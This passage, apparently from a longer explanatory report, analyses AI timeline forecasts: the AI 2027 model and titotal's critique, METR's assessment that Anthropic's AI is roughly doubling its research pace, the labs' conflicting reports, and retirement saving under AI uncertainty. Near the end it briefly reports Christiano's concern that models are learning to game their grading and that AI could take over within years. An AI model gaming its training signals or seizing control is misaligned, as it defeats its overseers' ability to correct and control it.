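Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph misrepresented their model, and they paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. They also dropped one argument for accelerating growth and promised to explain several points more clearly. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland said the rest of the model would put the chance above 10% even for someone who was sure the time horizon had no built-in tendency to accelerate. A revised version of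 the model already gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change the team's overall median, then edited this to say that it plausibly might.

Lifland and Titotal disagreed mainly about method. Lifland thought it better to estimate every important factor, even without data, than to leave some out, and called the result the least bad model available. Titotal thought that a complicated model with so little data could easily produce whatever its makers expected, and objected most of all to people basing life decisions on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* described the critique as valuable but too strict in places about how closely the model should match past data.

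One reader had never relied much on the technical analysis and treated the forecast as evidence of what well-informed people with a good record believed. That approach seems about right. Lifland acknowledged that he had probably fitted the inputs to his existing views to some extent, although the modeling had also changed those views. Treating the model and its makers' opinions as separate evidence would therefore largely be double-counting.

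The measurements since then have not settled which curve was right. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives a horizon of 1.9 hours by May 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon is 2.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours that month, longer than either curve predicts. METR's older trend, a doubling every seven months, would have given less than an hour. Titotal calculated that with Jurkovic's inputs and the extra speedups, the horizon would reach a month and a half by mid-2026, which was far too fast.

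### When detail should lower confidence

*AI 2027* owed some of its popularity to its detail, but in one sense a detailed forecast is less likely to be right. The conjunction rule of probability holds that several things cannot all happen with a higher probability than the least likely of them. If each step has a given chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chances multiply. Ten steps at 90% each give

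0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

so a story in which every step is very likely can still, as a whole, be unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky's planners made this mistake when they ignored ten unlikely delays.

*AI 2027* tells a detailed story that includes espionage, arms races and decisions by particular governments. Each uncertain detail makes the complete story less likely, even if it makes the story more vivid and believable, so the chance that all of it happens as written is tiny. The same rule applies to the central argument, which requires several things to happen. AI must automate programming, then research, and limited computing power must not hold back the faster research. For superintelligence to arrive by early 2028, every step must also happen on time.

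But many details in AI 2027 are not needed for its conclusion. In the story, China has brought its AI companies together into a national effort by mid-2026. That had apparently not happened as of August 2026. The story seems wrong on this point, but the error hardly changes the chance that an American company will automate its research.

The rule is also misleading when many paths lead to the same end. Suppose AI could become a superhuman coder in five different ways, through larger models, better training or some new method, and each way has only a 15% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

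1 − 0.85⁵ = 0.56

A story about any one of the five paths would probably be wrong, even though the result it describes is more likely than not. In practice, the paths share obstacles. If there is a 30% chance that a chip shortage blocks all five, the probability of that result falls to about 39%.

For each detail, readers can ask whether the conclusion would fail without it. They should multiply together only the probabilities of the details the conclusion needs, including any that critics think are missing.

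### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts swung widely in the year around publication. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, many people who follow AI began to expect AGI soon. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalled that in the second half of 2025 forecasts moved later than they had been before those models appeared. The gains from reasoning had not spread to other kinds of work as widely as people hoped, agents were too unreliable to be much use, and GPT-5 disappointed the public. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

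Measured progress was much steadier. Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one index, which began to rise two to three times as fast in September 2024 and continued at that rate, with GPT-5 on the trend. A forecaster who followed the index would have had little reason to push their AGI forecast much later in the autumn or bring it much closer at Christmas. But the index could not show when agents would become useful. Wiblin thinks that models' chance of failing at any single step finally fell low enough for people to hand over long tasks. The same threshold effect may have hidden progress from Valentine.

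The *AI 2027* team's forecasts moved in the same directions. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for two milestones, strong AGI and an automated coder. Strong AGI is AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
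|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Reports in the Guardian and elsewhere exaggerated the delay. They compared the old mode of 2027 with a median from the new model, so part of the reported change came from comparing different statistics. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario, corrected the reports in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

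According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by April the forecasts had moved earlier, mainly because time horizons kept growing at the faster rate. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. He based that change on an impression, the kind of input titotal had objected to.

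In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on the companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second, in its simplest form, assumes that the speedup beyond normal speed doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo thought that programmers at the leading companies worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19:

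5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August, the answer would be 33 months. This model is much less sensitive to its inputs than a curve that reaches infinity, but the inputs are no easier to measure. They come partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and METR's trials had shown how badly programmers can misjudge their own speed.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be, because the same person chose the inputs for each method. The update mentions that he and his colleagues might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

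The August medians also don't show how uncertain the team was. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070. They specified that these forecasts were for a world where only technical limits slowed AI down. In November they moved their forecasts earlier again.

### Grading the scenario's pace

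AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) also estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. By August 2026, the team had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

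A single percentage depends on choices such as how predictions are averaged and which forecast progress is compared with. The team's result for 2025 was 65% when it averaged its predictions by category and 75% when it averaged them one by one. The same measurements of time horizons showed progress at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph that titotal had criticized.

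The estimate also assumes that reality will keep the same pace relative to the story. Most of the story's acceleration comes in 2027, when AI takes over research. Being nearly on schedule in 2026 is good evidence about how fast AI was improving before then, but much weaker evidence about whether the acceleration will follow.

### What both sides agreed on

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term. They found none and wrote down what they agreed on instead. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), that November. Nicholas Carlini had brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

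"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that the world will not be normal at all if someone builds and deploys it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world. If it arrived that soon, their account in "AI as Normal Technology" would have failed.

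For the years before then, both camps thought it possible that AI would outscore the best human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team thought this only slightly more likely than not. They also agreed that nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend. Both supported several policies, including independent audits and more openness about what companies are building.

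Because of this overlap, much of the news about AI does not help to choose between the two accounts. Both sides expected record benchmark scores as well as agents that make mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* nonetheless explains why a middle ground is hard to find. The two sides disagree about whether automated research would lead to a rapid acceleration, and averaging their dates would not resolve that.

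In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan had looked for observations that would separate them. Cotra proposed several, and Narayanan agreed that they would count against his view:

- Training on games and simulations makes AI much better at open-ended tasks in the real world.
- A small team builds an agent that shops or plans a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general-purpose assistant that can send emails and book flights works well enough by 2026 that people want to use it.
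- AI companies let AI make broad decisions internally, such as leading teams and spending large sums.

He called the last of these "really strong evidence". Both supported rules that would let outsiders see whether it was happening.

Narayanan also thought people should judge whole worldviews by a collection of indicators, not only by narrow yes-or-no questions. That suits a claim like his, but it makes his account harder to score. *AI 2027* made numerical predictions, so its team could calculate that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, but nobody can do the same for a prediction that change will take decades.

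### The two accounts at the end of 2026

*AI 2027* predicted revenue well. In the scenario, the leading company's sales reached a rate of $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's reached $47 billion by May, and the company was ahead of the scenario's leader by September. This growth is faster than most people would expect from a technology held back by slow institutions. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because companies can spend a great deal on AI without changing how they work, and because some of the money came from programming, where people can easily check the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February.

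On capabilities, the answer depends on the task. A typical simulation that matched the AI 2027 story had an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The horizon would have had to double about every six weeks from May's 3.1 hours to reach that, compared with every four months on the fast recent trend. METR has also struggled to find tasks long enough to test the best models. For large programming jobs with easily checked results, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026. It also put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, which corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over 2.

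Both camps underestimated AI in mathematics. In November 2025, they expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, they were wrong within a year, when AI solved two Millennium Prize problems. They also expected AI to need supervision over long periods until strong AGI arrived, but thousands of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt harms nobody.

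"AI as Normal Technology" was more accurate about the untidy work it emphasizes. Wiblin described an AI that had been managing a shop in San Francisco, including its staff and suppliers. By July 2026 the shop's bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. On a new test made up of a month's office work in fields such as product management, the best model fully completed only about 3% of tasks, though stronger models have come out since. Wiblin thought that AI was clearly getting better at such work, but that nobody could tell whether this progress was catching up with its progress on tidier tasks.

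AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd confirmed in October. This fits the normal-technology account well, but it fits *AI 2027* almost as well, because in that scenario AI automates most of the economy only after becoming superintelligent. Suppose someone would expect to see no large effect in 2026 with probability 0.95 if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and 0.9 if *AI 2027* is roughly right. If they initially gave each view a 50% chance, they should now give the normal-technology account only about 51%.

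The speed of AI research is more informative, since the scenario depends on it and Narayanan agreed that evidence from inside the companies could change his mind. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make AI software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August the team still thought this was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Outsiders can't observe this speedup directly, so they rely on the companies' reports and on evaluators who see only what the companies show them.

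## Conflicting reports from the AI laboratories in autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described how much AI was speeding up their own research, and METR published its outside assessment of Anthropic. A few of these statements conflict, but most are compatible because they concern different companies or measure different things. Someone who read only the headlines might still have concluded that the pace of progress had doubled at one company and had not changed at another.

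### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analyzing the data. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

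Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

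The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes any later rate look better by comparison. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

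METR was confident that Anthropic's progress had not accelerated simply because the company was increasing its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

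Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on the removed evidence. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

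### What the three companies reported

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic said there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

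The factor of two matters because it is part of the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. In the first version of its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

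Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had. The disagreement with Anthropic is real but narrow, because METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall progress. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

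In September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the company said its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. On 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) how often the agents succeeded without help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

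Those success rates do not measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI had reported in September that they were giving agents increasingly complex work. The doubling understates the agents' improvement if the October tasks were harder than March tasks of the same length, and overstates it if researchers had instead learned which tasks suit an agent. OpenAI could have reported the same 46% whether the speed of its overall progress had doubled or stayed the same.

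Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, gives as its first finding that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). Its second finding is that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organization.

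Google's result does not contradict METR, which studied a different company. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research, or part of its acceleration may be recovery from the slow period. But Google's result is some evidence against the idea that any laboratory with strong models will automatically speed up.

The harder conflict is within Google. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. The term usually suggests AI that builds better AI with little human help, but here it covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, which is close to Google's second finding. AI could also contribute a great deal without raising the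 rate of progress, if research would otherwise have slowed as easy ideas ran out. A faster launch schedule does not require faster progress either, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. The two accounts still differ on what caused the recent gains, which Google credited to computing power and investment in October and its AI chief credited to AI in November. Seven weeks of new results might explain the change, but Google has not published figures that would show this.

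### Why faster employees do not mean equally faster progress

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its trial with open-source programmers gave it good reason to. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would be compatible with an overall doubling in speed.

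One reason is that AI may not help with everything a researcher does. If it makes half of a 40-hour week's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the same work takes 20 + 20/12, or about 21.7 hours, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

The other reason is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a model in which

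software progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

up to a constant. If research labor becomes 12 times as productive and the computing power stays the same, software progress speeds up by 12^0.55, or 3.9 times. Software is also only one source of better models, because companies train on more computing power as well. Suppose that better software normally accounts for half of overall progress and that the other half continues at its old rate. Overall progress would then be (0.5 × 3.9) + 0.5, or about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range.

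Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, tried to estimate researchers' output from another of Anthropic's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. A commenter on Kwa's note argued that if researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of useful code still needs as much of that work as before, then output of useful code could at most double. An eightfold increase would then mean either that researchers have found ways to use code that require less thought per line, or that much of the extra code has little value. Another commenter's experience fit the second explanation. They could now test product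 ideas more easily but found good ones about as often as before.

OpenAI expressed the same reservation about its own figures in September, writing that overall progress would probably not keep up with them because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### From a doubling to a factor of 1.7

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. The team behind *AI 2027* first had to separate AI's contribution from everything else that had sped up Anthropic. Simple subtraction would give 1.8, since 80% of a 100% increase is an 80% increase. But influences on the rate of progress tend to multiply one another, so it makes more sense to divide the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

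AI-driven acceleration = (total acceleration)^(AI's share) = 2^0.8 = 1.74

which agrees with the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. The remaining factor is 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the two multiply to 2.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. The table shows METR's central estimate, the two figures that would not have surprised METR, and the figure of 1.4 based on models from all developers.

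| Total acceleration | AI's share 80% | AI's share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), published later in the month, raises an objection that affects the second column. METR had ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as an explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli pointed to the computing power used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments as well. Tadepalli calculated that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

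Greenblatt's formula shows why. If research labor and computing power both double, software progress doubles, but the extra labor alone would have sped it up by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. One could reply that AI caused both increases, because Anthropic would not have wanted so much computing power without it. That is a good reply if the question is what would happen if Anthropic lost its AI tools. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for predicting what will happen if chips run short or governments restrict their supply.

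Lifland and colleagues also warned against confusing the factor of 1.7 for overall progress with a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity, which in Greenblatt's model would speed up software progress by only about a third. They put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which gave a factor of 1.9 for the end of 2026, but for software progress only. If software accounts for half of overall progress, an overall factor of 1.7 requires software progress to be 2.4 times as fast.

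The team had not expected this. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. He also gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The team defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, everyone on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

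They used several methods to arrive at a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' self-reported productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
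| Keep only the simulations from the August model that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of them are based on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures. If those are wrong in the same direction, most of the dates will be too.

### Doubting the model or the measurement

When a model gives an event a 4% chance and a measurement then suggests that it happened, a forecaster can conclude that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. The better conclusion depends on how much they trusted each beforehand.

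Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting a figure like this if AI were really speeding up Anthropic's progress by at least 1.7 times, and a 10% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 5. Someone who fully believed Kokotajlo's August model would put the odds of such a speedup at 4 to 96 before the report and 20 to 96 after it, or 17%. That person should conclude that METR had most likely overestimated the speedup. The likelihood ratio would have to be above 24 for them to think the speedup was more likely real than not.

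But nobody should have been that certain of a model with so many guessed inputs. Suppose the alternative to the August model is a faster one that gave the speedup a 40% chance. The table shows what people with different levels of trust in the August model should believe after the report.

| Trust in August model, before | Trust in August model, after | Speedup of at least 1.7, before | Speedup of at least 1.7, after |
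|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| 90% | 80% | 8% | 29% |
| 50% | 31% | 22% | 59% |

In the last row, the surprise gives the person reason to doubt both the model and METR's figures. They lose much of their trust in the model and still think there is a 41% chance that the speedup is smaller than METR's figures imply.

The method that gave February 2027 treats both the measurement and the model as correct. The team discarded every simulation that did not match the measured 1.7 and took the date from the few that were left. Those came from a part of the model's range to which it had assigned a very low probability. If the model was wrong about November 2026, there is little reason to trust what its rarest simulations imply about the months after. When the team also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for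 the model's mistake, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Their overall forecast of 2027 benefits from depending less on this method than on the simpler ones.

### Who revised and who did not

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave three days of talks in mid-November. In his Toronto lectures, he described a high risk that AI would take over within three years. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel a takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. He worries that companies train models to get high scores rather than to help people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Faster research leaves less time to correct this. Patel's revised forecast of 2030 rested partly on METR's report.

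Tom Davidson, who wrote the reports on explosive growth and on priors for AGI, separated two conclusions that many people had run together. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly toward expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting an "intelligence explosion" afterward, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses people. For that, a feedback loop has to hold at each of three stages:

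- Better models have to add a lot of research labor. Davidson now thought this effect much stronger than he had before.
- More labor has to increase the total research effort even if computing power does not grow. A doubling in speed counts against economists who expected a tight bottleneck here, but a shortage of computing power could still take effect later.
- More research effort has to produce better models. Some of the recent progress came more easily than expected, which raised his estimate a little.

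Davidson argued that anyone who accepts that progress sped up, but doubts that AI caused it, should raise their estimate for the third stage instead. Another possible explanation, based on Tadepalli's objection, is that the company used more computing power in its experiments. When Davidson republished the essay six days later, he made his first conclusion conditional on taking METR's report "at face value".

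Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people had overreacted. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought people should have revised their views months earlier based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. He is right about anyone who had fully expected METR to find a doubling, by the rule that present beliefs should already include expected evidence. Someone who doubted the companies' statements had more reason to wait, because METR could have found them exaggerated.

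Gary Marcus published his essay on the unraveling of generative AI eight days after METR's assessment. The problems he described can all persist while one company gets better at well-specified tasks. The Stanford panel's view of the limits of scaling is also compatible with METR's assessment, since METR did not think that faster growth in the computing power used for training had caused the acceleration. But if progress has doubled in speed for other reasons, the limits of scaling are a much weaker reason to expect a slowdown.

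### Weighing secret and interested testimony

An outsider who has not seen the hidden evidence can still estimate how strongly METR's report supports a doubling. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that METR would report a doubling if and only if it were real, and a 20% chance that it would report one regardless. The probability of the report is then 1 if the doubling is real and 0.2 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.2, or 5. The ratio cannot be higher for this reader, however convincing METR found the hidden evidence. For a reader who considers the two possibilities equally likely, the limit is 2.

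METR's past conduct supports the figure that reflects more trust. In 2025 it reported a slowdown that almost nobody had predicted. In May 2026 it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the company's evidence did not establish this. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey showed very little, and noted that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. An organization that only repeated what Anthropic wanted would probably not have written that. But METR depends on companies for access, and its work attracts people who take the dangers of AI seriously.

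Anthropic has reasons both to play up its progress and to play it down. A company about to sell shares benefits from a reputation for fast progress, but it risks lawsuits if it misleads investors, and its safety policy gives it a reason to delay admitting that it has crossed a threshold. In August, the public wording sounded less dramatic than the private numbers. Readers can infer almost nothing from the company's reason for the redactions, because it could give the same reason whether the hidden evidence was strong or weak. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

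Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight than those that serve it. Google would have gained attention by announcing an acceleration, which makes its October finding more informative, although a company also has reasons to sound reassuring in a safety report. OpenAI's remark that progress would lag behind its usage figures also deserves more weight, because it made the company's own news less impressive. Kavukcuoglu's comment should change an outsider's view much less, because he gave no numbers and was being interviewed about a successful product.

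People who rely on METR's report also simplify it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized it as Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out its limit to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) described the range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, although METR had said only that such values would not surprise it. A reader who finds the doubling in five sources that rely on METR should count it as one piece of evidence and use METR's own range.

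Independent evidence is scarcer. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models. These tests do not depend on Anthropic's secret data, and other people can test the same models. But the evaluators are again from METR, and one of them, Nikola Jurkovic, helped make the original *AI 2027* timeline forecast. The evaluators also found that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

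Anthropic's releases over the next year will provide a better check, one that outsiders can make without the redacted pages. If the company keeps improving its models at twice the old rate, they should gain about as much on the public Epoch index in that year as they used to gain in two. If they gain only as much as they used to in one, either METR measured a temporary speedup or its estimate was too high.

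## Saving for retirement under uncertain AI forecasts

People saving for retirement can't wait a year to see whether METR was right, because they have to decide every month whether to save or spend. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and eventually to give everyone whatever they wanted. The housing news site HousingWire quotes the condition he attached, "if any of the things that we said are true". In October, IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026) repeated the claim and noted that it was conditional.

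Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who works on AI safety, makes the same choice for the opposite reason. *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026) reports that Soares puts the chance of AI ending humanity above 50% and no longer pays into his 401(k), an American retirement account that many employers also pay into. *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that he has not added to it for a decade, so the news of 2026 cannot have prompted him to stop.

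Economists and financial writers mostly replied that nobody knows which future will arrive. In a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the economist Allison Schrager considered several possibilities. If AI resembles railroads or electricity, growth will stay modest and people will still have to pay for their old age. If it is far more powerful, it may cure diseases, so people will live longer and need money for more years. If it disappoints, share prices may fall and not recover for years. She agreed that saving would be pointless if AI killed everyone, but thought this too unlikely to base a plan on. The pension economist Olivia Mitchell called Musk's advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026).

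These replies give reasons someone might keep saving, but they don't show how much a given chance of extreme change should alter the amount. A simple model can show that, though its numbers are illustrative and not savings advice.

### A two-period model

Suppose a person has 100 to divide between two periods, working life and old age, and savings earn no interest. The person has log utility, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to their well-being. An extra 10 is therefore worth much more to someone who has 20 than to someone who has 80. If they save s, and q is the probability that their savings will matter, they choose s to maximize

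ln(100 − s) + q × ln(s)

At the best choice, moving a little more money into old age gains exactly as much as it costs:

q / s = 1 / (100 − s), so s = 100 × q / (1 + q)

| Chance that savings will not matter | Best saving |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 20% | 44 |
| 50% | 33 |
| 80% | 17 |

The formula treats Musk's future and Soares's alike because savings make no difference to how the person lives later in either one. Even a one-in-five chance of such a future, which is an extraordinary thing to believe, lowers saving only from 50% to 44% of what the person has. Musk's advice leaves out this probability. His conclusion follows if his predictions are certain, but if they have a 50% chance of coming true, the person still saves a third.

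*Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) was posted on the forum LessWrong after many people there had moved their AI forecasts earlier. One commenter's reply, which fits the last row, was that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they would have their whole life ahead of them.

In this version of the model, the best amount to save never falls to zero unless the person is certain that savings will not matter, because log utility makes having nothing to live on infinitely bad. It can fall to zero without certainty if the person will have other income in old age. If that income is 50, a 50% chance that savings will not matter is enough. Soares's choice could therefore be consistent with his beliefs. People who think he is making a mistake have to dispute either his probability or what he expects to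 live on if he is wrong.

### When AI threatens wages

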